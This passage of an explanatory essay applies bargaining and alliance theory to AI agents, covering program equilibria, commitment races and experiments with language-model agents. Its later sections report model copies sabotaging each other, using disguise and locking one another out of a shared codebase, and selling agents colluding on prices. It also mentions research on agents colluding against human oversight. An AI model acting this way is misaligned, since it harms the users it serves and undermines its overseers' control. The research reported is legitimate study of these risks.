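A victory doesn't always have this effect. If both allies survive it with enough strength to make a fight damaging, they have a bargaining range again and can expect to go on dealing with each other. The outcome therefore depends heavily on their relative strength after the victory and on whether either still needs the other's help.

### The alliance puzzle

The prospect of a later fight can also weaken an alliance before it has won anything. Economists call this problem the alliance puzzle, which Esteban and Sákovics analysed in 2003. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) works through a simple version, in which A and B are allies against C and the prize is worth 450. Each player chooses how much effort to put in, and can't get it back. The allies' chance of winning is their share of the total effort.

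If A and B will split the prize equally, each would gain 225 by winning, while C would gain 450. Each ally also benefits from the other's effort, so each would like the other to do the work. If A and B will instead fight over the prize under the same rules, each will spend 112.5 in that fight, so winning is worth only 112.5 to each.

The table compares these cases with a contest in which all three compete separately. It assumes that players care only about their own payoff and that allies contribute equally.

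| Arrangement | Combined effort of A and B | C's effort | Chance that A or B wins | Expected payoff for A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies who split equally | 50 | 100 | 1/3 | 50 |
| Allies who fight afterwards | 18 | 72 | 1/5 | 13.5 |
| No alliance | 200 | 100 | 2/3 | 50 |

Even with a guaranteed equal split, A and B gain nothing by forming an alliance, and if they later fight each other, they lose nearly three quarters of what they could expect on their own. This makes alliances a puzzle, but the model leaves out some obvious reasons to form them. In the model, allies can't achieve more together than the sum of their efforts, for example by combining different skills.

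### What former allies do in the laboratory

Ke and colleagues tested this model with students in Munich. In one version, two allies competed against a lone opponent for the prize and split it equally if they won. In another, the allies had to fight each other for the prize if they won. In a third, two people with no shared history fought over a prize.

Ke and colleagues report that former allies fought each other harder than strangers did, and that allies who expected this put less effort into defeating the opponent. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), allies together put in only half as much effort as their opponent, which is the ratio the theory predicts for an equal split. The effect of expecting a later fight may be less secure, because an early draft, based on 240 participants, concluded that this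 expectation did not discourage the allies, while the published article concluded that it did.

Unlike these allies, those in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2015) could choose whether to fight each other. In this experiment, 282 people played 24 rounds with changing partners for a prize of 450 tokens, worth €10. After a victory, each ally chose to split the prize or fight for all of it. If only one chose to fight, there was a 90% chance that the two fought.

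In the basic version, a peaceful split gave each ally 225. In the unequal version, it gave one ally 315 and the other 135, and the players learned who would get the larger share only after they had won. A fight between two players who care only about money is worth 112.5 to each, so even the player with the smaller share should choose to split.

Unequal shares nevertheless led to more fights, and disadvantaged players started them even when this lowered their expected earnings. The fights were also more wasteful than the theory predicts. In an earlier version of the paper, Ke and colleagues report that former allies spent an average of 165 tokens each. With an even chance of winning 450, a fighter could expect to keep about 60, less than half of the smaller peaceful share. Allies apparently expected these fights, because they put less effort into the joint contest when the shares would be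 unequal.

In two other versions, the allies made nonbinding statements before the first contest about whether they intended to split or fight, but this didn't reduce fighting. When the statements were public, most players said they would split, but they fought about as often as before. Fights were more likely, and fiercer, when one ally had contributed much more than the other to the victory.

An AI agent that cared only about its own payoff would accept 135 tokens rather than fight for an expected 60. The experiments show how people react to an unfair share more than how such an agent would behave. But an agent could have learned to care about doing better than its rivals, for example through competitive training. Ke and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given people a similar tendency. The failure of promises is more general, because the theory predicts it for players whose promises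 can't be enforced.

In both experiments the rules created the alliance, but Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let players decide whether to join one. Players with little motivation to compete wanted an ally whose effort they could rely on, while strongly motivated players preferred to stand alone. Still, players who had chosen to be allies seemed to try harder.

### Coalitions that can survive their own success

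Players who look ahead may refuse to join an alliance that would later turn on them. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) model this in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. Each player has some amount of power, and a group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else. The survivors can then do the same to one another, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it could both take over and be safe from further purges.

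Suppose A has power 3, B has 4 and C has 5. Any two could eliminate the third and seize everything. But if B and C eliminated A, C would then be stronger than B and could eliminate B as well. B can see this, so it refuses to join C. A would refuse to join either B or C for the same reason. All three therefore survive.

Now suppose A has power 4, the same as B. Together they have 8 against C's 5, and neither could eliminate the other afterwards. They can therefore safely join forces and eliminate C, even though C is the strongest of the three. A modest change in A's power determines whether the alliance forms.

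Larger groups can be safe too. If D, with power 10, joins A, B and C, the original three can eliminate D because their combined power is 12. Afterwards, none of the three has to fear the others, because they are back in the situation where no pair will form. An alliance of unequal members can therefore last if it has enough members to protect the weaker ones.

The model assumes that a party loses nothing by eliminating an opponent, that the stronger side always wins, and that everyone knows exactly how strong everyone else is. Its conclusions depend on small differences in power, which real parties would have trouble measuring.

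### Refusing an alliance and breaking one

The claim that mutually distrustful parties can't cooperate against a common opponent could mean that fear of a later fight will prevent the alliance, which leaves the opponent safe. It could also mean that the alliance will form but break up after it has defeated the opponent.

A party can rationally join an alliance that it expects to end in a fight between the allies. Suppose A and B each expect a payoff of 0.2 if they stay out of an alliance, and have a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 1 if they join forces. They know that if they win, they will fight over the prize, which will reduce each one's payoff by 0.1. If they are equally strong, each expects 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.24 from the alliance, so both join. If B has only a 30% chance of winning the fight, it expects 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.12 and stays out.

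B's decision also depends on how much it expects to get without an alliance. If it expected only 0.05, it would join even as the weaker partner. An AI system that expected its developers to replace it soon might be in this position.

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, alliances never win and then break up, because players refuse to join any alliance that would turn on them. The experiments of Ke and colleagues provide evidence about how hard allies fight and whether they break up, but not about refusal, because players couldn't refuse. Only Herbst and colleagues observed people deciding whether to join an alliance, and strong players were reluctant mainly because they didn't want to carry a weaker partner.

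Many alliances have formed despite obvious distrust. Ke and colleagues mention the pact between Hitler and Stalin, who divided Poland in 1939 and were at war less than two years later. Early in 1941, American officers preparing for talks with Britain warned that the British always had their own postwar interests in mind, but the two countries became allies anyway. Their alliance with the Soviet Union ended in the Cold War, but only after the allies had defeated Germany. So fear of a later conflict doesn't always prevent cooperation, though we can't tell from these cases how often it does, because alliances that nobody dared to form leave few records.

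## Readable code, joint successors and commitments

Wartime allies can't prove to each other what they will do after a victory, and they can't easily bind themselves in advance. Software agents might be able to do both, because a program can read, copy and rewrite other programs. Two agents could show each other their code, hand their resources to a single successor, or alter themselves so that they can't back down. These abilities could largely solve enforcement, but they do much less to settle how the gains are divided, and locking in demands could make disputes worse.

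### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who each submit a program to play a game once on their behalf. Each program can read the other's text before it chooses a move. In the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, both could submit this program:

- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

Each then gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1, so neither player gains by changing its program. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. It sustains cooperation in a single encounter, without the threat of punishment in future rounds.

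The same method can enforce unequal divisions. Suppose the program's text is "if the programs match, B cooperates and A cooperates with probability 1/2; otherwise, defect". A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5, and either would get at most 1 by submitting something else. This division required a δ of at least 0.84 in the repeated game, but here it doesn't depend on the agents' patience.

Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for these games. Players can sustain any payoffs they could reach by choosing moves independently, as long as each player gets at least its minmax payoff. For A and B, this includes every efficient division that the ordinary folk theorem allows. Readable code therefore solves the enforcement problem but brings back the selection problem, even in a game played once. If A submits the program that gives A 4 and B submits the mirror image, the texts don't match, both programs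 defect, and each player gets 1. Players who want the same division can also get 1 each if their programs differ by a single space.

Players who choose independently cannot use some attractive compromises, such as a joint coin toss. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which two players each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. The best equal result from independent choices is about 3.1 each, while a fair lottery over which player fights would give each 5 on average. Kalai and colleagues add a way for the players to run a fair lottery together, which lets them reach every feasible payoff above the minmax levels. The players then have better options, but also more possible outcomes to disagree about.

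Commitments that depend on each other can also be impossible to satisfy together. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. The remedy is to make each commitment depend on the text of the other, not on the resulting action. Tennenholtz's program does this by comparing texts.

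Other programs can cooperate with opponents whose code differs from their own. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Earlier work by Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though their reasoning looks circular.

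A program can also simulate its opponent. Suppose B's program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates A's program and copies its move. Without the outright cooperation, two such programs could simulate each other forever. Each time A's program defects, A gains 2, but B's program also defects with probability 1 − ε, and B's defection lowers A's payoff by 3. A therefore doesn't benefit on average from defecting if ε is at most 1/3. The probability 1 − ε has much the same role as the discount factor in a repeated game. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) finds that programs of this general type can't enforce every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, even with two players. The outcomes they can enforce still include more than one division of the gains.

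Real agents will rarely have full access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent may only be able to query another agent, or may know only that both come from the same model family. In their experiments with prisoner's dilemmas, more transparency increased both the cooperation that programs could sustain in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. These results concern enforcement, because the prisoner's dilemma has an obvious way to share the gains. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in agents that collude against human oversight, and suggest that developers could make collusion harder by controlling what agents know about one another.

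### Making failure cheaper

Agents that can't settle a dispute might still agree to conduct it less destructively. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players can agree beforehand to restrict the representatives' options and change their goals. The agreement is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been without it, however the representatives would have played.

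DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over territory. The parties could tell their representatives to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, which avoids the losses from fighting without making either side accept the other's claim. Like the lotteries Powell discussed, this one needs separate enforcement to bind the loser to the result.

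Agents can also become more reckless when failure harms them less. In the game of Chicken, each player dares or swerves, and both suffer badly if both dare.

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

In the symmetric equilibrium, each player dares with probability 1/6 and has an expected payoff of 2.67. Suppose the players find a way to reduce the damage from a clash, so that each gets −2 instead of −9, and the other payoffs stay the same. Each player now dares with probability 2/5. The chance of a clash rises from 3% to 16%, and each player's expected payoff falls to 2.2.

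Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this by improving every outcome in a way that preserves the players' incentives. In their version of Chicken, B also has an option to concede, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never choose it voluntarily, because swerving is always better for B. But the players can use it in a new game, in which each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They commit beforehand to what they will do for each pair of answers:

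- If both write "swerve", B concedes and A pays B 4.
- If only A writes "dare", B concedes and A pays B 3.
- If only B writes "dare", B concedes and A pays B 5.
- If both write "dare", a random draw decides whether both really dare or both swerve, with odds that give each −2 on average.

| | B writes "dare" | B writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **A writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

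Every payoff is now halfway between its old value and 5. This halves every gain and loss from daring, so a player who would have dared in the old game has just as much reason to write "dare" in the new one, and the players still compete over who gets to dare. In the symmetric equilibrium, the chance of a clash stays at 3% and each player's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

The players might not both accept a coin toss to decide who dares. If each expects the other to swerve, each expects 5 from the original game and only 3 from the coin toss. Each would also have a reason to claim that it expects 5, whatever it thinks. The new game avoids this problem because it is better for both players whatever they would have done in the original game.

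This argument assumes that players treat two games with the same structure the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally. It is plausible for agents that respond only to payoffs, but less certain for language models, whose choices can depend on the wording of the options.

Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games and looked for improvements of this kind. Without payments between the players, they found one in 9% of games. With payments, they found one in 46%, but in most of those games only one player could gain. Payments also create more ways to divide the benefit. Among the games in which both players could gain, they preferred different improvements in 39% of cases without payments and 63% with them.

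### Renegotiation between programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask how far programs could resolve this second dispute on their own. In their example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for A and B. One slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, another 1 to A and 3 to B, and a third 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, A and B both get nothing.

The assistants can fail to agree even though each can read the other's code. Suppose A expects B's program to demand B's favourite slot but give way to any program that always insists on A's favourite. A then does best to submit a program that always insists on A's favourite. If B reasons the same way, both programs insist on different slots and no meeting takes place.

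To limit the damage, each player can add a renegotiation step to its program:

1. Check whether the other program can also renegotiate.
2. Work out what would happen if both programs followed their original instructions.
3. If that would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, carry it out.
4. Otherwise, follow the original instructions.

If both programs propose the third slot, each player gets 1 instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding the step never makes a player worse off, as long as the other player doesn't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the programs propose different improvements, the result doesn't change.

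The players still have to propose the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's code. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under certain assumptions, each player is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee that both players get at least their own lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes.

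For example, in the game where plan X gives A 4 and B 1, and plan Y gives each 2, the floor is 2 for A and 1 for B. If A insists on X and B on Y, both get nothing. To avoid this, A can safely offer to accept any outcome that gives A at least 2 and B exactly 1, because B would get 1 even under A's favourite plan. Likewise, B can offer to accept any outcome that gives B at least 1 and A exactly 2. Only an outcome that gives A 2 and B 1 satisfies both offers. Armstrong's version of Yudkowsky's policy produces the same result. A should make its offer only when it would otherwise do worse, since an unconditional offer might replace a better deal.

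The guarantee can be very weak. If A and B are dividing a fixed amount of computing power, one efficient division gives A everything and another gives B everything, so the guaranteed minimum is zero for both. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcomes where only one player defects are efficient and give the other player 0, less than the 1 each gets from mutual defection. The guarantee helps a player only if its worst efficient outcome is better for it than a breakdown. This is more likely when agents are choosing among a few joint plans than when they can divide something however they like.

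The most doubtful assumption is that a willingness to renegotiate won't make the other player bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that B has no reason to do so, because A's additional offers never give B more than its floor unless B would have got more anyway. If A offered more, B could refuse A's favourite outcome to get the better offer. The programs must also be able to read each other exactly, know each other's payoffs and use a common format. Agreeing on the format, and on the rule for picking an outcome from the overlap, is a coordination problem but not a bargaining problem. Changes in the sets of acceptable outcomes can cancel any advantage one rule gives a player.

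More rounds of renegotiation don't raise the guaranteed floor, even if every round has to improve on the last. Suppose A believes that B will eventually accept almost the best possible deal for A. A will then offer B only a tiny improvement each round. If B believes the same about A, they finish barely above the floor. Renegotiation therefore rules out outcomes below the floor but doesn't settle which improvement above it to choose.

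### A joint successor

Instead of making an agreement, A and B could build a new agent and hand over all their resources to it. AI systems in one fictional scenario do something similar to enforce a treaty. The successor would maximise a weighted sum of their goals,

w × u_A + (1 − w) × u_B,

where w is the weight on A's goal. If A and B have the same beliefs and can use lotteries, every efficient outcome maximises a sum of this kind for some w.

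A merger would remove the commitment problem that Powell described, because there would no longer be two parties whose relative power could shift. But A and B would first have to verify the successor's goals and make sure that neither had kept anything back. If one party transferred its resources first, the other could also cheat during the handover.

Agents that merge into a joint successor still have to agree on how much weight it gives each agent's goal, because the weights determine how the gains are divided. Suppose the successor divides a fixed amount of computing power between two goals to maximize the weighted sum of their benefits, and the benefit to each goal is the square root of its share. The successor then divides the computing power in proportion to the squares of the weights.

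| Weight on A's goal | Computing power for A's goal | Computing power for B's goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 10% |

Choosing w therefore means choosing the shares. The split under equal weights depends on the units A and B use to measure their goals, so equal weights aren't neutral. If B used a smaller unit that made all its payoffs ten times larger, equal weights would give B's goal 99% of the computing power. The Nash rule or another fairness rule could set the weights, but A and B would then have to agree on a rule.

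The weights don't always fully determine the outcome. In the game with plans X and Y, the successor chooses X if w is above 1/3 and Y if it is below. At exactly 1/3 it is indifferent between X, Y and any lottery over them, so A and B would have to specify a fair coin toss separately.

Andrew Critch (2017) proved in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* that if A and B merge while holding different beliefs, an efficient successor must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. It must also shift its weights over time towards whichever party better predicted what the successor observes. When the successor observes an event to which A gave probability p_A and B gave p_B, it multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by p_A/p_B.

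Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A thinks the probability of a certain event is 2/3 while B thinks it is 1/3. If the event happens, A's weight becomes twice B's, and A's goal gets 80% of the computing power. If it doesn't, B's goal gets 80%. The arrangement is in effect a bet that both sides think is favourable, since each expects a benefit of 0.745, compared with 0.707 from a fixed equal split.

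Different beliefs can therefore make a merger more attractive, although they can rule out a peaceful division when both sides are confident of winning a fight. But A and B can't bet on who would have won a fight that never takes place. The bets can also have extreme results. If ten such events in a row went A's way, A's weight would be 1,024 times B's. B would then want to cancel the merger, so the successor would have to be built to prevent this. The parties would also still need to agree on the initial weights.

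### Racing to commit

The ability to make binding commitments also gives each agent a reason to bind itself first. Suppose A and B are dividing a surplus of 1, and A irrevocably commits to demanding 0.6. If B learns of this before making its own commitment, its best response is to accept 0.4, so B would like to commit before A does. If each needs a day to check what the other has done, both might commit to 0.6 on the same day. Their demands then add up to 1.2, and both get nothing.

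Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that commitment races could affect any agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether someone else deliberately left it with bad options, so it gives in when it can no longer change another agent's commitment. Other agents can predict this and have a reason to exploit it.

A race may also push agents to commit before they understand the situation. A might demand 0.6 without knowing that B can get 0.45 elsewhere, and lose a deal that could have benefited both. A might also avoid finding out what B has done, because learning that B has already committed would give A a reason to yield. Readable code could intensify the race, since an agent gains more from a commitment that others can quickly verify. Kokotajlo introduced these ideas in *The Commitment Races problem* as "strong claims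 vaguely stated and weakly held", and later added that they had stood the test of time.

One defence is to refuse to reward early commitments. If A knows beforehand that B follows Yudkowsky's policy for unfair offers, A gains nothing by committing to 0.6 first. But the policy commits B to a view of what is fair, and A may already have committed to a different one.

Conditional commitments could prevent some clashes. A could commit to demanding 0.6 unless B has made the same conditional commitment, in which case each takes 0.5. But A still has to choose between flexibility and insistence if B demands 0.6 unconditionally. The renegotiation method of DiGiovanni and colleagues offers little protection here, because its payoff floor is zero when the agents can divide the surplus however they like.

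Agents could also agree that commitments become binding only some time after the agents announce them. If A and B both announced demands of 0.6, they would see the conflict and could revise their demands. Each would still prefer the other to back down, so at the end of the waiting period they would be in the same position as bargainers facing a deadline. In the earlier example with demands of 0.6, such bargainers lost everything 4% of the time. This is much better than a certain clash, but the agents have to adopt the waiting period before either makes a binding commitment, and they need a way to detect secret commitments.

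The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligent agent could resist pressure from others by making its own commitment before simulating them. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster, a much weaker claim.

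More capable agents may be better at seeing the danger and designing safeguards, but they would need to do so before committing themselves. Skill at ordinary planning doesn't guarantee skill at this problem, and an agent trained mostly on tasks without rivals might never have had a reason to consider it.

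## Experiments on AI agents with conflicting aims

Researchers already run laboratory experiments in which AI agents built on language models, with conflicting aims, play bargaining games, negotiate contracts and work on shared computers. The agents often cooperate when one arrangement stands out, but have more trouble cooperating when one of them has to give way.

### Taking turns

A common test is the Battle of the Sexes, which has the same structure as the game in which A prefers plan X and B prefers plan Y. In two of the studies below, one player gets 10 and the other gets 7 if their choices match, and both get nothing if they don't. Players who take turns getting their preferred outcome average 8.5 each. If they randomize as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, they match 48% of the time and average about 4.1.

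In an early study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Elif Akata and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas but badly in the Battle of the Sexes, where it mostly kept choosing its own preferred option. People who play this game repeatedly tend to take turns, but GPT-4 didn't, even when its partner was a program that alternated between the two options. With the payoffs above, a player who always chooses its preferred option against such a partner averages 5 a round, while one who alternates in step with it averages 8.5.

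Later models differed widely in how well they coordinated. In the repeated games of *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended close to perfect coordination, GPT-4o reached a moderate level, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

### Habits that change between versions

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models' success rates at coordinating ranged from 62% to 85%, but their cooperation rates in games like the prisoner's dilemma varied much more, from 1.5% to 71.5%. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, both overall and in response to the other player's last move.

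| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash played much like grim trigger, while GPT-5 Nano defected whatever the other player did. Cooperation fell from one generation of OpenAI's small models to the next, but rose between generations of Google's. These changes are a problem for conventions that agents learn from experience, because an agent that had learned to work with GPT-4o Mini would have the wrong expectations about GPT-5 Nano.

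The coordination scores are weak evidence about disputes over shares because they combine two versions of the Battle of the Sexes with four other games, including one in which one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, also played only against scripted opponents, and only once per game and opponent, so their results can't show how two such models would settle a dispute with each other.

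One of the games does involve dividing a surplus of 100 tokens. Two players each claim a share, under the same rules as Schelling's division of $100. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41% on average, so two of them would typically agree but leave 18 to 36 tokens unclaimed. Models that cooperated more in other games didn't demand less in this kind of bargaining. But an equal split is such an obvious answer that the game hardly tests what agents do when each can defend a different division.

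### When a prompt supplies the convention

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that under certain assumptions, agents that reason about each other will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game without special training. Each agent must learn from past rounds what its partner is likely to do and respond nearly as well as possible. It must also have given some weight at the start to the strategy its partner is really following. The proof doesn't determine which equilibrium they approach, and the folk theorem allows a great many.

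In the experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played at least 200 rounds without exchanging messages. Kang ran each game 20 times with each of three ways of choosing a move:

- The direct method asks the model for a move, with its usual reasoning switched off.
- The prediction method asks the model what its partner will do next, and then for the best reply.
- The planning method asks the model which strategy from a list its partner is following. A separate program then simulates possible replies over many rounds and picks the best.

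In the Battle of the Sexes, all three methods led to one of the two matching outcomes in every late round that Kang scored. Kang then set the harder task of following one particular cooperative path. In this game, such paths include always choosing the same option and taking turns. The table gives the share of late rounds in which the pair followed the chosen path.

| Game | Direct | Prediction | Planning |
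|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Battle of the Sexes, payoffs unknown | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs unknown | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |

In the last two rows, the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy results. The planning agents still did much better than the others, but they were less reliable.

Kang's prompt described one cooperative pair of strategies and told each agent to strongly expect its partner to follow its part, so the agents didn't have to choose between equilibria by themselves. Kang did this to make it easier to select an equilibrium, and describes the experiment as a test of whether agents can carry out a plan once they have favourable beliefs. If A's developer had told A to expect one plan and B's developer had told B to expect another, the same kind of prompt could have made the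 dispute worse. The experiment shows that agents can keep to a demanding convention when someone supplies it, but not how agents that prefer different conventions would settle on one.

### Offers and vetoes

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, studied three-way bargaining in which each agent represented a different group. One agent publicly asked for a plan, another chose the only plan to be put to a vote, and all three then voted. A single "no" left every group with a fallback payoff. One game had these payoffs:

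| Plan | Proposer | Agent making the request | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The agent that had made the request would have lost 9 points under the offer and vetoed it, so everyone got the fallback. A selfish proposer who expected this would have offered the other compromise and got 57 points instead of 41. The proposer had nothing to gain by refusing to compromise, because there was no later round when the others might give in.

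This kind of mistake was common. In 60 games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, the agent at risk always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but only 6 games ended in such a deal. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Picking plans at random would have produced about 30 such offers, since two of the four plans benefited everyone. The voters were much more reliable. Across both versions, they approved all 37 offers that helped every group, and the agent whose group would have lost vetoed each of the other 83.

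The results also depended on the voting rule. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, two agents often agreed at the third's expense under majority rule. Of 24 offers, 15 passed, and each of those made one group worse off. When all three agents had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. Giving each agent a veto protected the weakest party but usually led to no deal.

Agents that can keep negotiating seem to do better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had agents with private information bargain over supply contracts. One extension covered 540 negotiations of up to ten rounds, in which agents earned nothing if they failed to agree. The agents captured most of the possible gains but took time to agree, and models from different providers tended to get different shares. The instructions in this extension left out discounting, so longer negotiations did not reduce the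 agents' payoffs unless they ran out of rounds.

Ideas of fairness may help explain why such agents reach deals. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents tended to cooperate in two games when they had the chance, including one in which producers' output affects the price. Fairness was central to the agents' written reasoning. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the prompts and the models. Agents that aim for a fair outcome may still use different standards of fairness, as the learning agents of Stastny and colleagues did.

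A readiness to compromise can also make agents easy to exploit. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, most agents based on models from 2023 did well as a group because they disarmed, but this left them open to players designed to exploit them.

### Three agents and one codebase

In the games above, agents choose from a short list of moves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict in which agents could do almost anything a programmer could. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave three copies of the same model access to the same Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. At first, no copy knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

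The three instructions conflicted because the program couldn't move entirely to Rust, Go and TypeScript at once. With every model tested, the copies quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own, and some used disguise or cut off the others' access.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- by force, when one copy locked the others out
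- by passivity, when all but one gave up
- by truce, when all agreed to a resolution, whether by standing down or in some other way
- without a settlement

With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly ended within two hours.

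The truce rate overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one copy won by locking the others out, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

These reversals are also hard to explain if a copy cared only about its assigned language. A copy that had locked the others out already had the whole prize and, under bargaining theory, no reason to share it. The models apparently also cared about things such as not harming colleagues or not exceeding their authority. In its reasoning during one conflict, Mythos Preview described a lockout as very aggressive and potentially harmful to real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless struggle that would leave the program unusable.

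In many truces, the copies didn't settle which language to use. They recognised that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. This is a sensible response to a mix-up at work. It also avoids the bargaining problem, because someone with authority over all three copies decides the outcome. Agents that have no shared authority, or don't want to involve it, would have to choose another way.

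### A contest that favoured one side

In several runs with Mythos 5, the copies did choose a language themselves. They agreed to a contest, tested how well the program performed in each language, and let the winner take over the codebase.

In one case, the copy assigned to Rust wanted a test that the others would see as objective and that Rust would probably win. It described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled", and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a measure because it favored Rust. Rust won, and the copies assigned to Go and TypeScript conceded, giving up what their own users had asked for.

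Even a biased contest can be a good way to award something that can't be split. Suppose the codebase is worth 1 to each copy, each has a one-third chance of winning a fight, and fighting reduces each copy's payoff by 0.1. A copy expects about 0.233 from fighting, so it should accept any contest that gives it at least a 23.3% chance of winning. The Rust copy could propose a test that it would win 53% of the time and the others would each win 23.5% of the time, and all three would prefer the test to a fight.

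However, if Rust was almost certain to win, the other two should have refused, at least if they cared only about their own languages. They may have misjudged the test, but they were copies of the same model and presumably knew about as much as the Rust copy did about how the languages perform. It seems more likely that they put considerable weight on ending the conflict or on the quality of the finished program. This would also explain why they accepted the result instead of continuing to fight, which Powell argued the loser of a lottery may prefer to do.

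The contest replaced a dispute about languages with a choice of test, and that choice largely decided the outcome. The Go copy might have done better on a test of how quickly the program could be built, and the TypeScript copy might have proposed testing how easily code could be shared with a web page. The contest worked because two of the copies accepted the third's test. If all three had insisted on their own, they would have been back in a bargaining problem.

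### Sellers that agreed quickly

Agents in another of Anthropic's experiments had much less trouble agreeing. Three to eight agents sold goods in a market. Each had the same wholesale cost and aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

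Such an agreement needs enforcement, because each seller could win all the customers by charging slightly less. If n sellers share the profit equally and any price cut leads to permanent competition with no profit, the earlier formula for grim trigger implies that they can keep prices high if they are patient enough that δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The threshold is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight.

They also had almost nothing to disagree about, because their costs were the same. They all wanted the same price, and equal treatment was the natural arrangement. Suppose instead that their costs differed, and that demand fell steadily as the price rose, reaching zero at a price of 100. A seller with a cost of 10 would want everyone to charge 55, while one with a cost of 30 would want 65. The sellers would have to bargain over the price before they could enforce it.

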